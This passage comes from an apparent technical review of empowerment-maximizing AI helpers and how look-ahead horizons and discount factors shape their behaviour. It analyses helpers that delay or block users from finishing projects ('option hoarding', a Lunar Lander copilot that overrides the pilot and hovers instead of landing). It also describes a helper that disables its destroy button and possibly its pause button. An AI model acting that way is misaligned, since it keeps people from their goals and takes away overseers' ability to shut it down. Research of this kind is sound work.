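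In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv build long action sequences in stages from the few that contribute most to empowerment. At each stage, their program groups sequences with the same outcome and keeps one from each group. With four actions, a full search over 15 steps would cover about 1.07 billion sequences. The program examined 33,792 by working in three stages of five steps and keeping 16 sequences after each stage.

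The selection has the opposite bias to random trials. In the gridworld, the program tended to keep sequences that were the only way to reach their end point, such as a straight walk to the edge of the agent's range, and it often kept a route through a doorway. Random trials miss these deliberate plans, so the method looks promising for long projects.

But a helper needs a score for each situation as well as a list of good plans. An agent with only 16 action sequences to choose from can have at most log₂ 16, or 4 bits, of empowerment. If the program finds 16 distinct outcomes from every starting point, a method meant to make long look-aheads computationally feasible again gives every situation the same score. Anthony and colleagues say that in this work they stopped using empowerment to rate states and instead used it to select useful action sequences. Keeping one sequence for every reachable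 state avoids the artificial limit but saves less computation.

### Look-aheads in two games

Anthony and colleagues later tested a version with two horizons. The program considers plans of n steps and rates each one by what the player could still do in the m steps after it. In a maze modeled on Pac-Man, three ghosts chased a player whose program had no instruction to survive. The researchers ran 100 games per setting from each of three starting positions. With m = 0, which is ordinary empowerment, raising n from 1 to 4 did not help the player survive longer. The program counted getting caught as one more possible outcome, like the pit in the earlier maze, so the player made no effort to avoid the ghosts.

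Adding even one step of m improved survival, and adding more steps improved it further. At one starting position examined in detail, the player needed a combined horizon of three or four steps to survive, and the gains leveled off at larger values of n. Rating what remained possible after each plan therefore improved survival more than lengthening the plans did.

The other game was based on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A look-ahead of four steps, which was ample for escaping ghosts, would have been useless here because the player could free each of the three trapped boxes only by a few exact series of moves. With n = 14 and m = 5, there were 268 million sequences for the first 14 steps, but they led to only 229 states. The program could keep four of the sequences. Over 100 runs, it chose a sequence that brought the first box all the way out 81% of the time, and the third 69% of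 the time. The second box could not get through its doorway within 14 steps, and the program moved it as far as possible in only 43% of runs.

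## Why a helper may delay the finish

A helper can keep a person from finishing a project, a problem called option hoarding, even when its look-ahead is long enough to support the project and short enough for the helper to tell situations apart. Finishing usually means giving up other options. For example, a buyer who signs for one house can no longer buy the others on the list. If finishing closes off more options than it opens, the person's empowerment drops when they finish, so a helper that maximizes empowerment has a reason to delay them.

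### A window that keeps moving

Suppose a traveler at a station has a one-way ticket that is valid to any one of eight towns. Each trip takes three days, the traveler can't afford a second ticket, and the helper books the trip. The helper looks ahead ten one-day steps, and the score counts which town, if any, the traveler has reached by then.

The traveler has nine possible outcomes before the train leaves (eight towns or none), worth 3.17 bits, and only one afterward, worth 0 bits. If the helper delays the booking by a day, the ten-day window also moves forward by a day, and the comparison is again 3.17 bits against 0. It will be the same next week, because the trip is always still possible within the window and the score is always higher if the traveler hasn't taken it yet.

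Changing the look-ahead or the discount factor doesn't help here. The comparison is the same with a look-ahead of 100 days. A more patient helper has more to gain from delay, because waiting forever yields a total of 6.3 bits at a discount factor of 0.5 and 317 bits at 0.99, while boarding yields none.

The calculation assumes that the helper would make the booking if asked. If the helper refuses every request, the ticket is worthless, and a score that took those refusals into account would count one outcome for the traveler instead of nine. This kind of hoarding can therefore occur only if the score counts options that the helper keeps the person from using.

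The pattern changes if the score counts only where the traveler is on day 30, because the look-ahead then shrinks from 30 steps at the start to ten on day 20 and two on day 28. On day 26, the traveler can wait another day and still reach all nine outcomes, so the helper delays. Day 27 is the last day on which the traveler can leave and arrive in time. The next day's score is zero whether or not they board, so the helper has no reason to obstruct or book the trip. From day 28 onward, no trip can finish in time. Like a helper with a two-step look-ahead, this one would then ignore a flooded railway line, because nothing after day 30 counts.

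A deadline works better if the helper has to choose a rule on day 0 and keep to it. "Book on request" leaves nine possible outcomes on day 30 and "never book" leaves one, so the helper chooses "book on request". The problem arises because the helper scores the situation again each day.

### When a longer window makes it worse

Some versions of empowerment count the whole path a person takes through the window as well as where they end up. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes a case where this goes badly wrong. A person stands in a hub with doors to several rooms. Each room is a possible goal, and nobody can leave a room after entering it. There is also a board of switches that serve no purpose. One helper policy makes the switches work and the doors useless, and the other does the reverse.

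With m working switches, the person has m + 1 distinguishable moves at every step, since they can flip any one switch or wait. Over a window of T steps, the score is T log₂(m + 1), which grows without limit as the window gets longer, even though the person can't reach any goal.

The working doors give a much smaller score, because the only things a person can vary are which room they enter and when. With N rooms that makes NT + 1 possible paths. Here are the scores in bits for three switches and eight rooms:

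| Window T | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.09 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.64 |
| 10 | 20 | 6.34 |

If a designer lengthened the window from two steps to three to make the helper more far-sighted, the helper would shut the person out of every room.

Counting only the final state removes the unlimited growth. Three switches have eight possible settings, worth at most 3 bits, and the doors offer nine outcomes, worth 3.17 bits. But a patient helper may still choose the switches. If it expects the person to enter a room immediately, the doors provide 3.17 bits once and nothing afterward, while the switches provide 3 bits at every step. With a look-ahead of three or more, the switches have a higher discounted total at any discount factor above about 0.05.

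### Two experiments from 2020

Du and colleagues tested their helper in two settings that differ in how much finishing limits later options. In their gridworld, where movable blocks trap a simulated person, the goal is an ordinary cell, so reaching it removes few options. In the spacecraft game, Lunar Lander, landing ends the game.

Du and colleagues ran some gridworld trials with the person starting in the center, with four blocks around them, and others with the person starting in a corner behind two blocks. They also tested an oracle, a helper that knows the true goal. The average number of steps leaves out failed trials.

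| Helper | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Center: success | Center: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two wrong candidates | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
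| Empowerment proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

In the corner, the trip took 28% longer with the empowerment helper than with the oracle, and in the center it took two and a half times as long. When a person has blocks on every side, moving any one block adds about the same freedom, so the helper often opens a side that faces away from the goal. Hoarding probably explains little of the delay. Trips with the proxy were slower still, and its inaccuracy sometimes led the helper to block the goal.

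Lunar Lander is a harder test because the player has to give up control to win. The player uses a main thruster and two side thrusters to steer toward a site between two flags, and loses by crashing, flying off the screen or running out of time. The software copilot receives the player's last 20 inputs but not the site's location. It overrides the player only when it rates the player's choice as clearly worse than the best one. Its reward combines successful landings with the empowerment proxy, which it computes from ten random trials in each state.

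Du and colleagues first used simulated pilots to choose c, the weight on the empowerment term. They tried values from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. At that setting, a pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 30.7% of games, compared with 8.5% when the copilot's reward had no empowerment term. A pilot that tended to repeat its last action did about equally well with the two copilots (37.3% and 38.4%).

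In the live study, 20 participants each played 25 practice games and then 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The researchers varied the order. The empowerment term raised the success rate from 17% to 33%. With it, players also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier, rating this 6.4 out of 7 on average, against 5.55 without it. That was the only survey difference on control, assistance or performance that remained significant after correction for the number of questions. Players described a steadier craft with less control over the left and right thrusters.

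When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. In the worst cases it prevented landing altogether. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues pointed out that the proxy might have this effect because more of the random trials end at the landing site as the craft gets closer to it. The spread of end positions therefore shrinks just as the player is about to succeed.

Lunar Lander is the clearest experimental case of a helper that keeps the user from finishing a task. It doesn't show which time horizon causes the problem, because Du and colleagues varied the weight on empowerment, not the horizon.

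A weight c that works for one discount factor γ can produce endless hovering at a higher one. If landing earns a reward R and the proxy has value E at each step of hovering, delaying the landing by one step gains c × E and loses (1 − γ) × R, because the reward arrives one step later. With R = 100 and γ = 0.99, each step of delay loses 1 point, so if E is 10, the copilot keeps hovering at any c above 0.1. At γ = 0.999, the delay loses only 0.1 points, and the threshold falls to 0.01.

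### An argument about spending

People debated the hovering copilot in the comments on Jacob Cannell's blog post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). The post argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of what people value, because most long-term goals call for the same early steps, such as gaining knowledge, health, wealth and influence. Over a long enough horizon, a helper that maximizes a person's empowerment would therefore follow nearly the same plan as one that knew the person's goals.

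One commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that such a helper would oppose any use of power, because using power uses it up. Cannell accepts that a long horizon favors keeping power over using it, and suggests setting the helper's discount rate to match the person's. But tuning the rate would not get the traveler onto the train, because waiting beats boarding at every discount factor above zero. A lower factor only shrinks the advantage, so something else in the reward has to outweigh it. Cannell also warns that too much tuning weakens the agreement between empowerment and long-term goals, and would rather cover short-term wants with learned human values. That brings back a form of goal inference.

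Stephen Zhao, in *All of Stephen Zhao's Comments + Replies*, used Lunar Lander as evidence that human empowerment isn't safe to maximize. People sometimes want to commit to a choice and accept the restrictions that follow. Zhao's examples are tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree in a protest.

Zhao sees no easy way to choose a cutoff. A short one makes the helper myopic, while with a long one the helper never lets the person spend money and always wants them to save more. Any fixed number also creates edge cases. With a cutoff of 365 days, for instance, a benefit that arrives on day 366 counts for nothing today and in full tomorrow, even though the project hasn't changed. A cutoff that adapts to the situation might avoid this, but Zhao doubts it would be simple to build.

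Cannell replied that hovering maximizes only short-term empowerment. In a more realistic world, the craft has limited fuel, a crash kills the pilot, and a pilot who lands safely may live for years. Landing then gives the pilot more power over the long run. Cannell attributes the hovering to bad settings and says the game is too short to tell us much about reality.

Cannell also replies that most "spending" converts one kind of power into another. Money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence, and the submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story. Cannell concedes that some spending is pure consumption, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home.

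The conversion argument depends on what the designer has put into the model. If the state includes a bank balance but no friendships, a dinner with friends is only a loss. If it does include friendships, their benefits count only if they arrive within the look-ahead. Suppose the money for the dinner could otherwise buy any of eight things, and the friendships open up a dozen new possibilities after 60 days. A helper with a 30-day look-ahead would discourage the dinner, and one with a 90-day look-ahead would support it. Either helper would discourage the solitary meal, as would a helper with any other look-ahead, because the meal adds only the pleasure of eating it.

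Cannell also argues that a helper seeking to empower someone would give them power over the helper itself, so the person could order it to stand aside. Empowerment was supposed to remove the need for corrigibility, meaning that the helper accepts correction from people. Another commenter, JenniferRM, objected that the design still needs corrigibility if people have to overpower or negotiate with the helper to get something they might legitimately want.

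### Testing the fuel argument

A simple model can test whether limited fuel makes a helper land. A craft hovers with enough fuel for 20 steps. The copilot can hold it at its present height, where the player can steer one cell in any of four directions or stay put at each step. Or it can land the craft, which takes three steps, after which the player gets out and walks around at the same speed. If the copilot is still holding the craft up when the fuel runs out, it crashes and the player has no options left. The scores in bits are:

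| Look-ahead n | Hold the craft up | Land, and life continues | Land, and the game ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.79 | 6.82 | 0 |
| 20 | 9.72 | 9.26 | 0 |
| 21 | 0 | 9.42 | 0 |

Hovering scores higher than landing as long as the look-ahead n is no greater than the remaining fuel. With a longer look-ahead, landing scores higher, as Cannell says, but only if the model includes what happens after landing. Lunar Lander ends at touchdown, so with a longer look-ahead both options score zero, and the empowerment score favors neither.

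The result also requires all crashes to count as one outcome. If the model recorded where the wreck lay, the player could still choose among 841 places to crash, and the score for holding the craft up would stay at 9.72 bits. Landing wouldn't score higher until n reached 24.

The window moves forward at every step, so the copilot repeats this comparison each time with less fuel. With n = 10, it hovers for 11 steps and lands when nine steps of fuel remain. With n = 3, the crash stays outside its window until two steps of fuel remain, which is too late for a three-step landing. With n = 21 or more, it lands at once.

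The helper stops delaying in the fuel example because waiting uses up fuel, which eventually lowers the score. The traveler's ticket never expires, so waiting removes no options and the helper can wait forever. Cannell's reply therefore works for projects where delay destroys options within the look-ahead and success leads to a situation with many options. A longer horizon does little for someone who wants to use up something that would otherwise last.

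### Choices that narrow a life

Many ordinary decisions fall somewhere between the spacecraft and ticket examples. Myers and colleagues describe one in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, where they call the conflict between empowerment and a person's goal perhaps the main risk of their approach. A family that has a child has far fewer choices of where to go on vacation, but nobody wants an assistant that hinders families from having children.

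The chance to have a child doesn't last, so waiting can mean losing it. But the score may treat the child as one option among many. If having the child rules out six vacation destinations and adds little that the model includes, letting the chance lapse lowers the score less than taking it. A broader model that includes the relationships and experiences a child brings could reverse the comparison. The designer would have to decide how to count those, and that choice would determine whether the helper supports the family.

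Effective empowerment, which Myers and colleagues use, reduces the conflict for some families. A couple who choose equally often among eight destinations have 3 bits of effective empowerment, which falls to 1 bit if a child leaves them with two destinations. A couple who go to the same lake every summer have 0 bits before and after having a child, so the score gives the helper no reason to discourage them from having one. Families who have used their options most widely are therefore the most exposed to this kind of interference.

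Myers and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently long horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of average reward, but this guarantee does little to protect such a couple. The average is taken over many possible goals, which the proof assumes are spread evenly over all the states of the world. Few of those goals would require giving up most other options, so a helper can do well on average while failing a couple whose goal does require it.

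### A helper that asks again, then obeys

Heitzig and Potham's helper, which asks for confirmation of an order, also delays an irreversible act but eventually carries it out. In their minimal model, the person wants either A or B, and the helper chooses beforehand how many times to ask. If the answers all agree, the helper obeys, and if they conflict, the process starts again.

Let ε be the chance that the person misspeaks each time, and k the number of times they must state their choice, counting the original order. The chance that all k statements are right is p = (1 − ε)ᵏ. The chance that they conflict is q = 1 − p − εᵏ. The person's discounted chance of getting what they want is then

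V = p / (1 − γ_hᵏ q)

where γ_h is the person's discount factor, as before. With a 10% error rate and γ_h = 0.99, the values are:

| Requests for confirmation | k | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.984 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.980 |

The first question provides most of the benefit, and the helper stops after two because the delay from a third would outweigh the errors it prevented. The helper asks more questions when the person is more patient. At γ_h = 0.999 the best number is three, while below about 0.75 the helper obeys the first order without asking.

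When the helper's own discount factor is 0, these requests serve only to avoid mistakes. A patient helper also asks because each extra round delays its action and preserves the person's choice a little longer, which resembles hoarding. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the number of requests rises with both the helper's patience and the person's.

The helper still obeys in the end because Heitzig and Potham calculate the person's power from what the helper will actually do. If it planned to ask forever, the person could get neither A nor B, and the calculated power would be lower. This distinguishes their helper from the one that never books the ticket.

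In the minimal model, the helper also commits to the number of requests before the person speaks. Without that commitment, a patient helper could hear the last confirmation, reassess the situation and decide that one more question is worthwhile. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with a single perfectly rational person, the helper does at least as well by committing to its best plan at the start, provided that the commitment doesn't change the person's habits. But real people make mistakes and change their minds, and a plan for a long project may be too complicated to explain in advance.

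Their full objective also gives extra protection to a person's last few options. For one person with X equally certain options, the helper's reward is −1/X¹·¹ under the settings in their gridworld experiment. Going from four options to two lowers the reward by 0.25, and going from two to one lowers it by 0.53, although each step removes one bit. The helper therefore loses the most reward at the end of a project, when the person settles on one of the last two outcomes.

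The same reasoning applies when a person wants to end the helper itself. Heitzig and Potham consider a helper with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. The helper will generally leave only the pause button working, because destroying it would permanently remove the options it gives the person. It enables the destroy button only if it thinks the person is very unlikely to press it. If the helper rates its own help highly enough, it may disable the pause button too.

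## Averaging over many horizons instead of picking one

No single horizon suits both a gate that shortens today's walk and a project that pays off after 400 steps. Some researchers therefore combine many horizons into one score. Their methods replace the fixed horizon n with one or more discount factors, which the designer still has to set.

### Adding up the scores

In October 2025, *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* introduced discounted empowerment, which adds up the scores for every look-ahead from one step to a maximum:

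E_λ(s) = Σ λᵏ · Eₖ₊₁(s), for k = 0, 1, 2, …, H

Eₖ₊₁(s) is ordinary empowerment with a look-ahead of k + 1 steps, λ is a weighting factor above 0 and at most 1, and H is the length of an episode (one complete run of a task). Schneider and colleagues set λ to 0.95 and H to 32. This gives the one-step score a weight of 1, the ten-step score 0.63 and the score with the longest look-ahead 0.19. The weighted average look-ahead is about 12.6 steps.

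Adding the scores from many look-aheads keeps the total from being the same everywhere. In the empty room of ten cells by ten, an 18-step look-ahead gives every cell the same score. The discounted sum is about 10 bits higher in the middle than in a corner, because shorter look-aheads give the middle a higher score. A larger H wouldn't reduce this difference, since every look-ahead of 18 steps or more adds the same amount to each cell's total. The sum also gives a helper a reason to open the gate that cuts a walk from 90 steps to 2, because opening it raises the score at every look-ahead from 2 to 89 that the sum includes.

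In the gridworld experiments, an agent maximized its own empowerment as practice for reaching particular goals, and there was no person for it to help. For the simpler learning algorithms, the researchers tested every possible goal, which took 835 runs per algorithm.

Schneider and colleagues compared horizons using REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Fixed look-aheads reduced the benefit of practice when they were too short or too long. The agent did well with discounted empowerment, and changing λ made little difference. They conclude that their method removes the need to find a horizon that suits the environment.

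The benefit of practicing was clear for REINFORCE and smaller for an actor-critic method, which also learns to predict future reward. Two more advanced algorithms worked from images. With practice, DQN learned faster and ended with better results, while PPO showed no clear improvement. Another test used a noisy gridworld that pushed the agent off course 20% of the time, but it used a fixed look-ahead of five steps, so it doesn't show whether the discounted version copes with noise.

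### λ and H are still choices

In these experiments, every episode lasted 32 steps, which determined H. A person's life isn't divided into such episodes, so the designer of a helper would have to choose H. The cap on H also limits how much λ can matter. Raising λ from 0.9 to 1 only increases the weighted average look-ahead from about 9 steps to 17.

For a helper, both numbers can decide whether it helps at all. In the earlier trolley example, the helper can clear a long lane only by pushing the trolley into the mouth of an alcove, which costs the person two nearby cells. With a single look-ahead, clearing the lane scores higher from n = 6 onward. In the discounted sum, the look-aheads from one to four steps all count against clearing it, and they have the largest weights. The sum has to extend further before clearing the lane scores higher:

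| λ | Longest look-ahead the sum must include |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 12 |
| 0.85 | 16 |
| 0.8 | no length is enough |

Averaging solves the problem of a horizon that is too long, but here it worsens the problem of one that is too short. With λ = 0.8, the helper would never clear the lane, no matter how large H is or how far the lane extends.

After practicing, the REINFORCE agents in the gridworld trained for up to 16 million more steps with a reward for the actual goal. This extra training could correct bad habits from a poor setting, but a goal-agnostic helper never receives it.

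Averaging doesn't stop option hoarding either. For the traveler with the one-way ticket, waiting scores higher than boarding at every horizon of three days or more, so once the sum includes the three-day horizon, it favors waiting at any λ.

### A random look-ahead with one γ

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* handles many look-aheads by drawing one at random. Its method is called Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR. A successor representation is a learned summary of which states tend to follow the present one. The helper maximizes the expected value of

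Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s₊ | sₜ), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here aₜ is the person's action at step t, and s₊ is the state K steps later, with K drawn from a geometric distribution. The same γ sets both the average of K and the weight γᵗ on later scores. At γ = 0.9, the helper's scores are nine steps ahead on average, and each depends on a state about ten steps after that, so the outcomes that affect its scores are about 19 steps away on average. At γ = 0.99, they are about 199 steps away.

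Discounted empowerment counts everything a person could do with a sequence of actions, whereas ESR counts only the effect of the next action, assuming the person then behaves as usual.

A random look-ahead can also miss choices about timing. Suppose a nurse signs up to work either odd weeks or even weeks, and the state records only whether the nurse is at work. If the week is known, the state reveals the choice completely, which is 1 bit of information. If the number of weeks elapsed is unknown, the state reveals only about 0.0005 bits, assuming one-week steps and γ = 0.95. A designer can restore the full bit by including the date in the state.

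Myers and colleagues estimate the score by contrastive learning, which trains neural networks to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. A real pair matches an earlier state and action with a later state that followed them in the recorded data, while a mismatched pair takes the later state from a different example. One network has the person's action as an input and another does not. After training, the difference between their outputs estimates how much more likely the action makes a later state. If stepping left makes a later state four times as likely as it is on average over the person's usual actions, the difference is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The helper receives this difference as its reward.

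The first test compared ESR with AvE, Du and colleagues' method, in their gridworld of movable blocks. With two blocks, the methods reached similar rewards, though ESR learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than a helper that acted at random.

The second test used Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together. A program trained to imitate human players took the person's role. The average rewards were:

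| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one Coordination Ring game, the helper waited for the simulated person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to it, although filling a second, nearly full pot might have finished a dish sooner. Myers and colleagues explain that the helper follows the person's lead because this increases the effect of the person's actions.

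Myers and colleagues reported results only for γ = 0.9, apart from the test with a planning discount of 0. Their experiments show that a score covering about ten steps can work in small games, but not how much higher or lower γ could go, or what it should be for a longer task.

### What the reward theorem guarantees

The theoretical case for a long horizon is a theorem by Myers and colleagues that links effective empowerment to reward. Rearranged, it reads

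J ≥ (e/β) · √E

J is the reward the person collects, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over many possible goals. E is the total effective empowerment, measured in natural units of about 1.44 bits each, and e is about 2.718. β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. With β = 10 and E = 1, the average reward is at least 0.27. Doubling this guaranteed minimum requires four times the empowerment. For a given E, the guarantee is weaker for people who choose more reliably. With E = 1 and β = 100, it is only 0.027.

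In the proof, as γ approaches 1, the future state becomes so distant that a single action no longer affects it directly. The action and the future state are then connected only through the person's goal, which influences both the action and where the person tends to end up. The action therefore can't carry more information about the distant future than about the goal. The proof then shows that actions can depend strongly on the goal only if the person is collecting reward.

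The theorem holds for "sufficiently large" γ, but the proof doesn't specify a threshold, so a designer can't check whether 0.99 is large enough. Raising γ to be safe can make the score useless. Suppose a person picks one of two rooms at random at every step, so each choice affects only where they are at the next step. The score for one choice is 0.19 bits at γ = 0.5, 0.007 bits at 0.9 and 0.00007 bits at 0.99. A more patient helper adds up more of these scores, but the total still falls, from 0.38 to 0.07 to 0.007 bits. More generally, if one person has a fixed goal and fixed habits in a world where nothing is permanent, every situation's score approaches zero as γ approaches 1, which leaves the helper with a flat score.

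The theorem's second condition is that all goals are equally likely, where a goal is a way of dividing a fixed total weight among all the states of the world. In a world of 100 states, only about 0.3% of goals put even a tenth of the weight on any one state, and the chance that one state gets more than half is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁷. But a person who wants to finish a degree or land a spacecraft cares mostly about a few outcomes. The assumption makes such goals so rare that they hardly affect the average. Myers and colleagues say that the argument also works for other distributions of goals, with a correction that favors commonly desired states. To make that correction, a designer would need to know what people tend to want.

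The third condition is that the person can reach every state from the start, given enough time. The proof also requires that the distant future not depend on the present state. That assumption is reasonable in a game that restarts after each round, but it fails for the traveler, who can't leave the town they choose, and for the many projects that end with a permanent change.

Even when all three conditions hold, a helper with an average reward of 0.27 could achieve the full reward for 27% of goals and none for the other 73%. It doesn't estimate goals, so it can't detect when a person has one of the neglected goals.

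### Separate discount factors for person and helper

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 design uses separate discount factors for the person (γ_h) and the helper (γ_r), so a designer can make the helper patient without assuming that the person is.

The person's discount factor still has a lower and an upper limit. In this design, a goal that the person can certainly reach in d steps counts as γ_h²ᵈ of a goal. With one-day steps, γ_h has to be about 0.9995 for a job that becomes available after a two-year course to count as half a goal. But a high γ_h gives nearby situations similar scores. In the ten-by-ten room, with every cell as a possible goal, the middle scores 0.85 bits more than a corner at γ_h = 0.9, 0.11 more at 0.99 and 0.01 more at 0.999. The difference never quite reaches zero, but a small error in the helper's model could outweigh it.

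The design also penalizes trading power at one time for power at another. With one person and the gridworld settings, the reward formula −1/X¹·¹ gives −0.467 per step for 1 bit of power (X = 2), −0.218 for 2 bits (X = 4) and −0.102 for 3 bits (X = 8). Here are three plans for two periods, with γ_r = 0.99:

| Power in period 1 | Power in period 2 | Discounted sum of bits | Helper's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
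| 2 | 2 | 3.98 | −0.433 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.97 | −0.567 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.99 | −0.563 |

This helper clearly prefers the steady plan, while one that added up bits would be almost indifferent. It would not accept a drop from 2 bits to 1 in the first period for any amount of power in the second. The drop lowers its reward by 0.249, and more power in the second period could raise it by at most 0.215, because the reward can never rise above zero.

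Most of this penalty comes from the part of the formula that protects people with little power. Heitzig and Potham add an exponent, η, to limit trades across time. Their example has two people. In one future, the first person has 1 bit of power and the second has 2, and then they swap. In the other, both have 1 bit and later both have 2. At η = 1, the helper values the two futures equally if it doesn't discount. At η = 1.1, the value used in the gridworld, it favors the swap, but by less than 1%.

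The penalty matters for any project that starts with a sacrifice. Suppose the two-year course cuts a person's power from 2 bits to 1 while it lasts, then raises it to 3 bits permanently. A helper that added up discounted bits would support enrolling if its γ_r were above about 0.99905 per day, an effective horizon of just under three years. With the penalty, γ_r would have to be above about 0.9995, an effective horizon of a little over five years. At 0.99, the helper would oppose the course with or without the penalty.

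The two discount factors interact here. The calculation assumes that γ_h is too low for the future jobs to add much to the person's power before the course ends. With a higher γ_h, those jobs count toward the person's power from the day the person enrolls, so enrolling may not reduce measured power at all. A designer who finds that the helper opposes long projects could therefore raise either discount factor, with different side effects.

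In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for combining power over time from a list of requirements. For example, moving power to an earlier time must improve the total, and reducing all of a person's chances by the same factor must not change which future ranks higher. These requirements leave three possibilities: a plain discounted sum of bits, a formula that favors uneven power over time, and one that favors steady power, which they choose. The requirements restrict γ_r to between 0 and 1 but don't determine its value. Heitzig and Potham call the discount factors and η normative parameters, meaning that setting them involves a value judgment.

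A cutoff can also return when a program computes the score, because the program has to stop after some number of steps, n, if the full future is too long to calculate. The 2025 paper gives an upper bound on the resulting error that is proportional to γ_r^n, so a more patient helper, whose γ_r is closer to 1, needs a later cutoff. At γ_r = 0.99, γ_r^n is still 0.37 after 100 steps and takes 459 steps to fall below 0.01.

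Heitzig and Potham set both discount factors to 0.99 in the key-and-door gridworld to encourage farsighted behavior. The helper treated every open cell as a possible goal and succeeded in all five runs.

The helper's patience probably mattered here because the helper doesn't always take the highest-scoring action. It is only more likely to take better actions, to a degree set by another parameter. Suppose it had to choose once between doing nothing and a plan that would double the person's attainable goals after 20 steps. With the gridworld's other settings, it would favor the plan by about 18 to 1 at γ_r = 0.99, but by only 1.4 to 1 at 0.9. The experiment didn't vary either discount factor, so it doesn't show how low they could go before the helper stopped fetching the key.

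## Helping only up to the person's next decision

The rules so far set how far into the future the score counts. Another kind of rule sets how much the helper does before it hands control back. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, October 2025) applies this idea to coding assistants with a training method called Empower.

The assistant suggests the next stretch of code, like autocomplete, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. Long suggestions often start well but then add an assumption that the programmer didn't intend and has to fix. Empower trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

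### The stopping rule

Training starts from finished programs. The method picks a random point in each program and treats everything before it as what the programmer has typed so far. A language model then estimates how likely the rest was, one token at a time (a token is a word, a symbol or part of a word). The assistant learns to write the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η

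P, the probability of the whole continuation, is the product of its token probabilities. The designer chooses the threshold η, measured in bits, and the condition is equivalent to P > 2^(−η).

For example, suppose a programmer typed `for i in` and went on to write a loop that checks a list of prices. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Next token | Its probability | Probability of the continuation so far | Bits used |
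|---|---|---|---|
| `range` | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| `(` | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| `n` | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| `):` | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| new line | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| `if` | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.98 |
| `prices` | 0.50 | 0.13 | 2.98 |
| `[i]` | 0.90 | 0.11 | 3.13 |
| `>` | 0.40 | 0.05 | 4.45 |

With η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above 80%, so it ends at the new line, just before the programmer decides what the loop should do. With η = 4, the probability must only exceed 1 in 16. The continuation then extends through `if prices[i]`, so the assistant learns to choose what the loop tests and leave only the comparison to the programmer.

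Because the threshold works as a budget that even predictable tokens use up, a suggestion can also end where the person has no decision to make. If every token has a probability of 90%, a budget of 0.32 bits covers two tokens and a budget of 4 bits covers 26. At 99% per token, the same budgets cover 22 and 275 tokens.

### A one-step score and help of any length

Empower's score measures how much information the person's next token carries about the future text. Ellis and colleagues describe it as the effective empowerment of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* with γ = 0, which leaves only the immediate effect of the next action.

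A token can't carry more information about the future than there was uncertainty about the token itself:

I(next token; future text) ≤ H(next token)

Calculating H exactly would require a full model of the person's habits, so the method estimates it from a single sample, −log₂ P for the token the person actually wrote. By this estimate, writing predictable text gives the person little empowerment, so the assistant writes that text and leaves the person to decide where the text is harder to predict.

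The inequality guarantees a low score for predictable tokens but not a high score for surprising ones. If the future state is the full program text, it includes every token the person typed. The two sides of the inequality are then equal, as they are for the agent that senses all its own actions, and the score measures only surprise. A variable's name scores as high as the choice of algorithm if both are equally hard to predict. A designer could avoid this by scoring what the finished program does instead of its text.

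The score's time horizon is therefore separate from how much help the assistant gives at once. Empower's score covers one step, but a suggestion may be two tokens long or two hundred. The gridworld helpers use a score that covers many steps, but they help one move at a time. So a long suggestion from Empower doesn't mean that the assistant has considered the long run. The theorem linking effective empowerment to reward doesn't apply to Empower either, since it holds only when γ is close to 1.

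The short score does avoid option hoarding. Suppose the traveler with the one-way ticket is filling in a booking form. An assistant with a strict threshold would complete the name, the date format and the other routine fields, leave the destination blank, and complete the rest once the traveler had chosen a town. It never compares the traveler's options before and after the trip, so it has no reason to delay the booking. But it also has no reason to clear a fallen tree or make room for a two-year course, because it only does what the person was already likely to do next.

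### Simulated tests against fixed lengths

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with a language model simulating the programmer. The simulated programmer worked on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks, while the assistant was given only the code written so far. In each round, the programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to ten tokens. The programmer had at most 50 rounds and couldn't change earlier code.

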